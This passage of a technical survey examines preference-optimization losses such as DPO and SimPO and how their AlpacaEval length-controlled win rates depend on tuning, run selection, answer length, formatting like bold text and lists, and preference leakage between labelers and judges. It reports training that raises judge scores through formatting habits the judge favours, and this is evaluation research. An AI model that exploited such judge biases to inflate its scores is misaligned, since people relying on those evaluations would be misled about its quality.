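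The researchers also showed that the LC win rate still responds to length. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on preference pairs with word limits, where a better answer lost if it exceeded the limit. The resulting model could write to a requested length, and changing only that length moved its LC win rate between 23% and 29%. At the best setting it scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a much stronger model on the ordinary leaderboard. This six-point range is larger than the gap between most of the nine losses in Meng and colleagues' comparison, so two methods can appear to differ in quality when they differ only in how long they make a model's answers.

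Their alternative is to state a length limit in the instruction. For each AlpacaEval instruction, they took the shortest of the answers from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, used its word count as the limit, and made that answer the baseline. A tested answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically, so a model cannot raise its score by writing past it. Otherwise the judge compares the two answers as usual, without seeing the limit.

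This version of the test produces a different ranking. GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 release exceeded the word limit in 49% of cases and won 29% of comparisons. Llama 3 70B Instruct exceeded it in 10% of cases and won 38.5%, more than any other model tested, including GPT-4o. On the ordinary leaderboard, Llama 3 had an LC win rate of 34.4%, compared with 55.0% for the same release of GPT-4 Turbo. Much of the reversal comes from how often each model kept to the word limit, which the original test does not measure.

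## New training objectives on the length-controlled score, 2024 to 2026

Once the leaderboard corrected for length, researchers began to compete on the length-controlled (LC) win rate. SimPO, the best-known new objective of this period, raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's LC win rate from 26.0 to 44.7 while making its answers slightly shorter, so verbosity cannot explain the gain. But ordinary DPO reached 40.3 in the same experiments. The learning rate, the labels and the effort spent tuning the DPO baseline often made as much difference as a new loss, though papers in this line of work usually credit their gains to the loss.

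### SimPO's loss

Meng and colleagues begin by noting that DPO's implicit reward depends on a reference model, but the trained model generates answers without one. A model can therefore satisfy DPO's loss on a pair and still assign the rejected answer a higher probability. In the DPO-trained model they checked, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

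SimPO uses that average, multiplied by $\beta$, as the reward. With $a(y)$ for the average log-probability per token of an answer $y$, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SimPO} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(a(y_w) - a(y_l)\big) - \gamma\Big)\Big], \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

Removing the reference model cuts training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%. Length normalization, which means dividing by the number of tokens, $|y|$, removes the sum over tokens that makes DPO sensitive to length. The margin $\gamma$ is the amount by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the rejected answer's.

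For Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2.5 and $\gamma$ to 1.4. If both answers have the same average log-probability, the expression inside $\sigma$ is −1.4 and the loss is 1.62. The loss falls to 0.693, the value at which DPO starts, when the preferred answer's average is 0.56 higher. At that point, a typical token of the preferred answer is about 1.75 times as likely as a typical token of the rejected one.

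Removing length normalization lowered the LC win rate the most, from 21.5 to 11.9 for Mistral 7B in the Base set-up and from 32.1 to 19.1 in the Instruct set-up. Answers also grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters in the Base set-up but got slightly shorter in the Instruct set-up, so the normalization does more than limit length. Setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered the win rate by 4.7 points in the Base set-up and 1.2 in the Instruct set-up. As the researchers raised $\gamma$, the reward ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the LC win rate rose and then fell, so fitting the preference labels more closely did not always improve the score.

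Length normalization also raised DPO's LC win rate from 15.1 to 21.0 in the Mistral Base set-up, almost to SimPO's level, but lowered it from 26.8 to 21.7 in the Instruct set-up. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because the preference pairs in the Base set-up have a strong length bias, while preferred and rejected answers in the Instruct set-up are about equally long.

### SimPO against DPO and its variants

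The main comparison covers nine losses in four set-ups. The table gives LC win rates, with average answer lengths in characters below.

| | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| Best of six other variants | 14.7 | 25.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
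| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| Length, starting model | 914 | 1,676 | 1,082 | 1,899 |
| Length, DPO | 1,477 | 1,808 | 1,585 | 1,837 |
| Length, SimPO | 1,868 | 2,193 | 1,795 | 1,825 |

SimPO beat the next-best method by 3.6 to 4.8 points in every set-up. Its answers stayed the same length only for Llama 3 8B Instruct. In the Mistral Base set-up they doubled in length and were 26% longer than DPO's. Meng and colleagues describe this as minimal length exploitation because SimPO's LC win rate is higher than its raw win rate. That is true in three of the four set-ups, but for Mistral 7B Instruct the raw win rate was higher, at 34.8.

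The seven older variants did much worse against DPO than their own papers had suggested. Meng and colleagues tuned every method and found that many variants had no advantage over standard DPO. Across the 28 comparisons their results allow between these variants and DPO on the LC win rate, DPO loses three, all to R-DPO and none by more than 2.3 points. They suspect that earlier researchers underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines.

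Other benchmarks partly supported SimPO's gain. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B Instruct's score rose from 22.3 to 32.6 with DPO and to 33.8 with SimPO. Its MT-Bench score was 8.1 before training and 8.0 after either method, but this is weak evidence for or against a gain because MT-Bench separates similar models poorly.

Better preference labels raised scores more than switching from DPO to SimPO did. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with ArmoRM as the labeler, DPO rose from 40.3 to 48.2 and SimPO from 44.7 to 53.7, so DPO with ArmoRM's labels beat SimPO with PairRM's. IPO gained 11 points from the same change. They observed that the losses differed less once the data was good, and on the raw win rate DPO and SimPO tied at 47.5. ArmoRM may also rank responses more like AlpacaEval's judge does, in which case part of the gain would be specific to this benchmark.

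The highest score came from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Meng, Xia and Chen report in *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* that its LC win rate was 51.1 before training, 67.8 after DPO and 72.4 after SimPO. Training took about 100 minutes on eight H100 processors. GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 release, a much larger model, scored 55.0. The researchers used only automatic scores during development. When they submitted the model to Chatbot Arena, it placed 25th, while the original Gemma placed 36th.

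DPO alone produced 78% of the length-controlled gain on Gemma, 76% on Llama 3 8B Instruct with PairRM's labels, and only about half in the Mistral Base set-up. SimPO's loss raised the score further in these experiments, but most of the gain on the strongest models would have happened without it.

### Taking the objectives apart

In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) examined which parts of the new losses help. They sorted more than ten DPO variants into seven components, added these to DPO, and trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on ArmoRM's rankings. GPT-4 Turbo, the usual judge, and Llama 3 70B both scored the results. The table shows how adding each of six components to plain DPO changed the LC win rate.

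| Component added to DPO | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Llama 3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +2.4 | +3.6 |
| Rejection sampling (training answers chosen to resemble an ideal model's) | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Margin, as in SimPO | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Contextual scaling (pairs weighted by the reference model's uncertainty) | −0.7 | +2.3 |
| Mixed reference model | −1.7 | +2.9 |
| IPO's squared loss | −2.4 | +0.4 |

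Four of the six components lowered the score with one judge and raised it with the other. Only length normalization clearly raised it with both. The seventh component, a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, lowered the score by 4.4 points with GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers added it to length-normalized DPO.

The components also interact. Zhao and colleagues built their own method, RainbowPO, by adding the useful ones in sequence and tuning after each step. DPO alone scored 41.9, and length normalization raised that to 44.3. Adding the mixed reference model, which had hurt DPO on its own, raised it to 47.5. A change to the learning-rate warm-up, which is not part of the loss, added another point, and contextual scaling brought the final score to 51.7. Because the researchers kept whatever raised the AlpacaEval score, this procedure is itself a small hill climb, and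 a different order might have led to a different method.

Adding a margin did not help DPO in these tests, so Zhao and colleagues looked for another explanation of why it helps SimPO. They argue that $\gamma$ takes the place of the reference model that SimPO lacks. Suppose an imaginary reference model gave the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by the same amount in every pair. Length-normalized DPO with that reference would be identical to SimPO. Their mixed reference combines this imaginary model with the real one.

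*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view, describing SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model, which makes every token equally likely. Taken literally, that reference model would give a margin of zero, because every answer would have the same average log-probability. The proposed method does not depend on this point, and replaces the fixed margin with one that varies from pair to pair, depending on how far the model being trained has already moved from its reference in favor of the preferred answer. The paper reports an LC win rate of 58.7, which would put an 8-billion-parameter model ahead of GPT-4 Turbo.

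In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight losses, giving each the same amount of tuning. They used a common training procedure and tried at least 24 combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate for each loss. They conclude that previously reported advantages over DPO often disappear after tuning.

ORPO is designed to combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, starting from a base model. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way had an LC win rate of 14.8%. When Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the model first and then trained it on ORPO's preference term alone, the score rose to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. The standard deviations are about 0.8 points, so the two methods are level. In a related experiment, adding a tunable $\beta$, which the original ORPO lacked, raised the score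 by another 3.5 points.

Tuning changed the order of the methods. In the comparison by Meng and colleagues, IPO's LC win rate was 11.8 in the Mistral Base set-up, about half of SimPO's. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the same two public datasets, IPO had the highest LC win rate of all eight losses.

A difference between pairwise and pointwise losses did remain. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) are pointwise and push each answer's score up or down separately. Pairwise losses generally scored higher on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. There are 70 ways to assign four of the eight methods to one group and four to the other, and for the Llama model this assignment gave the most extreme difference on every measure, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014.

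Gorbatovski and colleagues think pointwise losses waste capacity by continuing to adjust the scores of pairs the model already ranks correctly. Pointwise and pairwise losses barely differed on a 3-billion-parameter model, and seven of the eight losses won more than 90% of comparisons on an easy summarization task. The finding applies to training on fixed pairs. In iterative training, SPPO, whose loss sets a separate target for each answer, beat DPO.

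New losses may also be worth having because they are easier to tune. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, criticize the habit of comparing the best run of a new method with a baseline at default settings. They used about 86,000 GPU hours and searched widely over settings for DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO, training Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on safety and helpfulness data. A separate reward model scored the answers, so these results don't depend on AlpacaEval's judge.

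The three methods were nearly equal at their best settings. SimPO's average score was 2.7% above DPO's, and its answers won 51.1% of direct comparisons. DPO fell further behind when the researchers compared each method's run at the 75th percentile, where its answers beat SimPO's only 44.3% of the time. Many DPO runs failed to improve on the starting model. A group that can do only a few runs would therefore have good reason to choose SimPO, even if a thorough search would bring DPO close to it.

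### DPO baselines ten points apart

A new loss's win over a published DPO score is only as reliable as that score. Several papers report training Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, and their LC win rates range from 38.0 to 48.2. Of the two papers from 2026, *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues) reports 46.4 for DPO, and *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun) reports 41.8.

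The starting model scored 26.0 before training in Meng and colleagues' experiments, 22.9 in Zhao and colleagues' and 28.5 in Chen and colleagues', possibly because the sampling settings differed. Zhao and colleagues raised DPO's score from 38.0 to 41.9 by training for three passes through the data instead of one, and to 43.7 with further tuning. This total gain of 5.7 points is larger than SimPO's original lead over DPO. ORPO's score varied even more, from 22.9 after one pass in Zhao and colleagues' study, the same as the starting model's, to 38.1 in Meng and colleagues' study, which used the same prompts and reward model.

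SimPO has been compared with DPO often enough to show a pattern. The table lists comparisons on finished chat models, with the DPO result before the slash and the SimPO result after it.

| | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Meng and colleagues, PairRM labels | 40.3 / 44.7 | 37.9 / 40.5 | 1,837 / 1,825 |
| Llama 3 8B, Meng and colleagues, ArmoRM labels | 48.2 / 53.7 | 47.5 / 47.5 | 2,000 / 1,777 |
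| Llama 3 8B, Zhao and colleagues, one pass | 38.0 / 48.0 | 37.4 / 41.2 | 1,989 / 1,730 |
| Llama 3 8B, Zhao and colleagues, three passes, tuned | 43.7 / 48.4 | 43.9 / 44.6 | 2,284 / 1,843 |
| Llama 3 8B, Sun | 41.8 / 44.0 | 39.5 / 37.7 | 1,909 / 1,763 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Meng and colleagues | 67.8 / 72.4 | 65.4 / 65.9 | 2,016 / 1,833 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Sun | 66.9 / 73.1 | 70.4 / 66.1 | 1,900 / 1,754 |

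SimPO has a higher LC win rate than DPO in all seven rows, by 2 to 10 points, so independent groups have reproduced its advantage on this score. Their raw win rates are often close, and DPO's is higher in both of Sun's comparisons. SimPO's answers are shorter in every row, and its lead appears mostly when the regression estimates how they would do at the baseline's length.

Many readers benefit when shorter answers get equal approval. But in the experiment with word limits, changing only the requested length moved the LC win rate of a version of this Llama model by six points, and most of SimPO's leads in the table are six points or less.

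### How much the best of 16 runs overstates

A score on 805 instructions has a sampling error. If every verdict were a clear win or loss and the model won half of them, the standard error would be

$$100 \cdot \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

Chen and colleagues report an error of this size. Zhao and colleagues report an error of about 1.5 points for the raw win rate, where the judge's fractional preferences reduce the variation. Their error for the LC win rate is about 0.8 points, because the regression explains part of the remaining differences between instructions.

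Reporting only the best of several runs turns this error into a bias. Suppose a group trains 16 equally good models with different settings and reports the highest score. The largest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard error of 1.8 points, the winner will therefore look 3.2 points better than it is, on average.

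That figure is an upper estimate, because the 16 models answer the same instructions and face the same baseline answers. If the set happens to include many instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo answered badly, all 16 scores rise together. This shared luck cannot lift one model above the others. Only the part of the error that is specific to each model affects the choice, so if the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected excess shrinks to

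$$1.77 \times SE \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

| Standard error | Excess of the best of 16, independent errors | Excess with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Real settings also differ in quality. If one is ten points ahead of the rest, it will win despite the noise, and its score will hardly be inflated. The calculation matters most late in a climb, when the leading settings are close together. It also leaves out the randomness of training, because a second run with the same settings would produce a somewhat different model.

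The bias largely cancels if both methods get the same number of attempts, but not if one gets more. The search ranges that Meng and colleagues list allow 12 combinations for DPO and 48 for SimPO. The best of 48 equally good runs exceeds the best of 12 by about 0.6 standard errors, or roughly one point at most. Uneven search could therefore produce a lead of one point, but not four or five.

AdaDPO is a useful test case because Chen and colleagues trained both their method and DPO with the same 16 combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate. They observe that DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer faster than it raises that of the preferred one. If the preferred answer's probability is 0.10 and the rejected answer's is 0.02, the loss is five times as sensitive to a change in the rejected answer's probability as to an equal change in the preferred answer's. AdaDPO compensates by giving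 the preferred answer a larger $\beta$ as training makes it relatively more likely, up to twice the normal value. As the researchers acknowledge, DPO is already balanced when measured in log-probabilities, so the imbalance exists only in raw probabilities.

AdaDPO's best run had a length-controlled win rate of 48.3, compared with 46.4 for DPO's best. The gap is about one standard error, so these two runs are weak evidence that AdaDPO is better. DPO was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard, 42.9 to 41.5, also within the margin of error.

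Across the full set of runs, AdaDPO had the higher LC win rate in 13 of 16 settings. If each comparison were a coin toss, 13 or more wins would happen about 1% of the time. AdaDPO had the higher raw win rate in only 9 of the 16, and nine or more wins would happen by chance 40% of the time. The comparisons share prompts and training data, so they are weaker evidence than 16 independent tosses. They still suggest a small but consistent advantage on the LC score, and little or none in the judge's verdicts before length correction. AdaDPO's answers were shorter in 12 of the 16 settings, the same pattern as with SimPO.

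Chen and colleagues also tested different values of the ceiling on AlpacaEval and call the results robust between 1.5 and 2.5. The LC win rate was 43.7 at 1.5, 44.2 at 2 and 40.5 at 2.5. The 3.7-point drop from 2 to 2.5 is about twice the lead of the best AdaDPO run over the best DPO run.

### The score in 2026, and changes of judge

Sun evaluates DPOP only on AlpacaEval and also uses AlpacaEval to choose the method's settings. Before training, the reference model generates its most predictable answer to each prompt. The loss penalizes that answer only for pairs in which the rejected answer is still more likely than the preferred one. The penalty is meant to move the model away from its original behavior where that behavior conflicts with the labels.

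Sun compared three kinds of penalty, four ways of weighting it and a range of strengths, and ranked them by LC win rate. The best version scored 46.4 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and 78.2 on Gemma 2 9B. On Llama it led SimPO by 2.3 points, but the fifth-best setting scored 43.5, below SimPO's 44.0. Picking the best of so many settings could by itself account for much of that lead. The Gemma result is firmer, since all five of the best settings beat the strongest competitor, AlphaDPO, at 74.9. Sun leaves tests of reasoning, factual accuracy and safety to future work.

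AlphaDPO scored 41.5 in Sun's Llama experiment, slightly below DPO, despite its reported advantage. This score isn't directly comparable to the 58.7 in the original paper, because the name of Sun's dataset suggests that PairRM labeled it, and Meng and colleagues had gained eight or nine points by using ArmoRM's labels instead.

Some papers keep the AlpacaEval name and the 805 instructions but change the judge or the opponent. When Zhao and colleagues had Llama 3 70B judge the same answers, their first three-pass DPO model scored 57.8 instead of 41.9. SimPO's lead over tuned DPO also shrank, from 4.8 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge to 0.8 with Llama 3 70B. On the raw win rate with Llama 3 70B as judge, DPO led 58.2 to 56.5.

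Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, changed both the judge and the baseline. They average the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and they compare each trained model with its own starting model instead of GPT-4 Turbo, so a score of 50 means no improvement.

In experiments by Meng and colleagues, DPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's score against GPT-4 Turbo from 26.0 to 40.3. By a rough conversion under the Bradley–Terry model, the trained model would beat its starting model about 66% of the time. A paper could therefore correctly report the same progress as 40 or 66, depending on the opponent. The standard judge has been unavailable since March 2026, so new results will have to rely on replacements, and readers can safely compare methods only within one study.

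Najafi and Fyshe could not reproduce SimPO's advantage over DPO. DPO beat SimPO in all their experiments, on models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters. They note that Meng and colleagues updated all the weights of larger models, while their own 8B model was trained by adjusting only a small set of added weights. SimPO's lead may therefore depend on model size or on updating all the weights.

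### What the climb cost on other tests

After Meng and colleagues released their Llama 3 models, users reported that the models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates and tested it on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects).

| | LC win rate | GSM8K | MMLU |
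|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 10 × 10⁻⁷ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B with DPO | 67.8 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B with SimPO (released) | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |

Changing the learning rate alone moved Llama's length-controlled win rate by 15 points, three times the usual difference between SimPO and DPO. The first 18.6 points of improvement barely lowered scores on the other tests. Doubling the learning rate from there added 9.1 points but lowered the mathematics score by almost 20. The researchers had released the version trained at the highest rate, which is the one someone looking only at AlpacaEval would choose.

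Gemma's LC win rate rose by 21 points while its mathematics and general knowledge scores barely changed, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Changing Gemma's learning rate made little difference. Meng and colleagues don't know why the two models behave so differently.

In the earlier comparison on Llama with PairRM's labels, DPO and R-DPO lowered mathematics scores even more than SimPO did. The starting model scored 68.7 in that comparison, which used a different version of the mathematics test. The three losses with the highest LC win rates had the three lowest mathematics scores: 50.7 for SimPO, 49.8 for DPO and 43.9 for R-DPO. CPO and ORPO, whose losses also train the model to imitate the preferred answer, scored 67.4 and 64.6 but gained only two or three points on AlpacaEval. Adding an imitation term to SimPO, this time with ArmoRM's labels, raised the mathematics score from 55.7 to 64.1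 but lowered the LC win rate from 53.7 to 41.4. All nine losses raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions.

Najafi and Fyshe measured the trade-off more systematically. They tracked the average accuracy on ten tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading alongside the win rate, over five passes through the data and three values of $\beta$. Their method, MMPO, mainly raises the probability of the preferred answer and adds a DPO-like term to keep that answer ahead of the rejected one.

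On a 360-million-parameter model, DPO had the highest win rate of any method, 71.8, after a single pass with the smallest $\beta$. Its accuracy at that setting was 35.0, about 1.5 points lower than at MMPO's best setting, which had a win rate of 67.5. DPO's most accurate setting reached 36.6 but had a win rate of 57.1. With more training, the win rate of the first DPO run fell from 71.8 to 53.2. A group that kept only its best checkpoint would have missed this instability.

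At 8 billion parameters, DPO did better than MMPO on both measures. DPO's most accurate setting won 64.0% of comparisons and averaged 59.2% on the ten tests, while its setting with the highest win rate won 64.5% and averaged 57.4%. Selecting by AlpacaEval win rate therefore lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and raised the win rate by only half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

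## What the judge rewards besides length

A model whose answers are the same length as the baseline's can still raise its LC win rate without giving better information. It can bold key phrases, break paragraphs into lists, or write in a style that GPT-4 tends to rate highly. The regression behind the LC win rate corrects only for length, though Dubois and colleagues note that anyone could add terms for other known biases.

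### Bold text, lists and links

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, studied six features of answers besides length. They first counted how often each feature appears in preferred and rejected answers, using about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, 170,000 AlpacaEval verdicts on 258 models, and 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs labeled by GPT-4. In the table, the number before the slash is the percentage of preferred answers with the feature, and the number after it is the percentage of rejected answers with it.

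| | Chatbot Arena voters | AlpacaEval's judge | UltraFeedback labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6 / 4.5 | 42.8 / 16.8 | 3.2 / 2.6 |
| Lists | 38.8 / 31.7 | 61.7 / 50.0 | 34.5 / 27.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5 / 15.8 | 23.3 / 21.8 | 22.5 / 24.0 |
| Affirmative opening ("Sure, ...") | 7.3 / 6.5 | 10.1 / 9.1 | 10.9 / 11.7 |
| Links | 1.2 / 1.1 | 1.6 / 1.3 | 3.2 / 2.3 |
| Emojis | 0.7 / 0.6 | 2.0 / 1.4 | 1.1 / 1.0 |

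People and AlpacaEval's judge both prefer answers with bold text and lists, the judge more strongly. But the AlpacaEval column probably overstates the judge's preference for bold text. Every comparison there is against GPT-4 Turbo, which beats most models, so most of the preferred answers are GPT-4 Turbo's, and the counts partly reflect how it writes.

A controlled test avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues had seven open chat models answer Chatbot Arena prompts, picked answers that contained a given feature, and made a copy of each with the feature removed. They built 200 such pairs per feature and counted a tie as half a win. An unbiased judge would choose the version with the feature about 50% of the time.

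| | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo favored all six features. ArmoRM, the reward model that labeled the data for SimPO's highest Llama scores, was neutral on lists and tended to score answers with links lower, but it chose the bold version in 98% of pairs. Training on ArmoRM's rankings could therefore teach a model to use bold text, which AlpacaEval's judge also favors. However, the percentages show the direction of a preference, not its strength, because a reward model almost never gives two answers the same score and even a tiny difference counts as a full win.

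OffsetBias is a version of the reward model FsfairX that other researchers retrained on data meant to remove several known biases. It has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX, but a stronger preference for lists.

Formatting can also reverse a verdict. In one example, GPT-4 compared two correct calculations of the shadow cast by a 60-meter building and preferred the more rigorous one. When the researchers put parts of the other answer in bold, GPT-4 preferred that answer.

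### How training amplifies a formatting habit

Very little biased data is enough to give a reward model a preference for formatting. Zhang and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback pair that contained the feature they were studying and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose lists 51% of the time and bold text 57.5% of the time. When they added a few hundred pairs in which the formatted version of an answer won, making up 0.7% of the data, these figures rose to 77.5% for lists and 88% for bold text. For lists, 0.14% of the data was enough to reach 71.5%.

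The researchers next used a reward model with both biases to train a Llama 3 8B model that had been fine-tuned to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. The one-round and three-round DPO runs used the same number of prompts.

| | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | LC win rate | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2 | 76.9 |
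| One round of DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| Three rounds of DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8 | 73.6 |

Over three rounds of DPO, the share of answers containing bold text rose from almost none to a quarter. The LC win rate also rose in every round, so the researchers could not have used it to detect that the reward model was faulty. An earlier model, trained from the same starting point with a different reward model, had reached an LC win rate of 31.3.

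It is unclear how much of the 23-point gain came from formatting. The study doesn't report an LC win rate for the same training with an unbiased reward model. The mathematics score also rose over the three rounds, so the model probably improved in ways other than formatting.

DPO can push a formatting habit far beyond anything in its training data, as it does with length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* describes an experiment with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which wrote about six bold section headings per answer before training. The researchers gave it pairs in which an answer with three headings beat an answer with two. Training the model to imitate the three-heading answers lowered its average to 4.4. Training it on the pairs with DPO raised the average to 81, and nearly every word became a heading. The model had learned from the pairs that more headings are better, but no pair showed an answer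 losing because it had too many.

### GPT-4 at both ends

In much open work, GPT-4 models both label the training data, sometimes indirectly through a reward model, and judge the trained model. Researchers often train reward models on a mix of UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores and other data, as was done for FsfairX. The reward model then ranks the answers used to train a language model, and GPT-4 Turbo judges that model's output.

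If GPT-4's judgments favor features unrelated to quality, a model trained on its labels can learn those features and score higher when GPT-4 judges the test. Such a model should then do better with a GPT-4 judge than with an equally capable judge from another company. The advantage should shrink as the labeler and the judge become less closely related. It should also be larger for models that imitate GPT-4's answers than for models that learn only from its labels, because only the answers contain GPT-4's wording and layout.

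Training on UltraFeedback's labels encourages bold text less than GPT-4 Turbo's preference for it would suggest, because the preferred answers contain bold text only slightly more often than the rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues think the difference is small because GPT-4 scored four specific qualities, such as truthfulness, instead of giving one overall preference.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the wider prediction in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They then trained copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate each set of answers, starting from base models to avoid influence from earlier chat training. Each copy is a "student" of the model it imitated. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the students' answers against each other.

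Let $WR(i,j)$ be the win rate of model $i$'s student when model $j$ is the judge, and let $m_i$ be that student's average win rate with judges $i$ and $j$. The preference leakage score measures how far each judge's verdict on its own student exceeds the average:

$$PLS(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{WR(i,i) - m_i}{m_i} + \frac{WR(j,j) - m_j}{m_j}\right)$$

On AlpacaEval's instructions, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student to Gemini's 55.1% of the time. Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student 36.8% of the time and its own 63.2%. GPT-4o's win rate for its own student is 20% above the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, and Gemini's is 17% above the average for its student. The leakage score is the mean of these two percentages before rounding, 18.4%.

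The pair of Llama and Gemini had a similar leakage score, 19.8% with Mistral students, but the pair of GPT-4o and Llama scored only 1.4%. A low score does not prove that neither judge is biased, because two judges with the same preferences would agree on every pair of answers and score zero. A high score also does not show which judge is biased. To find out, Li and colleagues had three people compare answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the human majority, Gemini favored its students most and Llama least, with GPT-4o in between.

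The researchers then varied the relationship between the training data and the judge, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| | Leakage score on AlpacaEval | Leakage score on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Student imitates the judge's answers | 18.4% | 28.7% |
| Student imitates another student of the judge (new prompts) | 26.3% | 18.3% |
| Judge is a close relative of the data's source, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o | 7.6% | 10.1% |
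| Judge is a more distant relative, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo for GPT-4o | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Student trains with DPO on the judge's labels | 2.7% | 7.7% |

These results fit the predictions fairly well. Leakage is smaller when the judge is less closely related to the model that supplied the training data, and far smaller when the student learns from that model's preference labels instead of its text. In the DPO experiment, the students trained first on human-written answers and then on pairs of sampled answers labeled by GPT-4o or Gemini, with the same model serving as labeler and judge.

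When win rates are near 50%, a leakage score of 2.7% means the two judges differ by about 2.7 points on the same student. That is small compared with the gains of ten or more points that many groups reported on AlpacaEval, but as large as some of the gaps between competing losses. The experiment covered only one round of DPO, and leakage might accumulate over several, as formatting did.

Much of the leakage appears to come from surface features of the text. Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the answers to change one kind of feature while keeping the meaning. In the comparison between GPT-4o's and Gemini's students, removing stylistic habits cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. These figures are approximate because rewriting could also blur other differences between the answers.

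The judges did not seem able to identify answers from their student models. When the researchers asked them directly, they did no better than guessing, yet a small text classifier identified the source of an answer 82% of the time.

Li and colleagues treat three Vicuna models as students of GPT-4 and find that the models rank on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than in Chatbot Arena. This evidence from the public leaderboard is thin, because it rests on three models and a difference of about one place in a list of some 40.

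### Changing the judge or the labels

Dubois and colleagues ran a small test of whether judges favor their own answers. Three models judged the same answers, with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, so its score is always 50. Each row gives one judge's scores for the other four models.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
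| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

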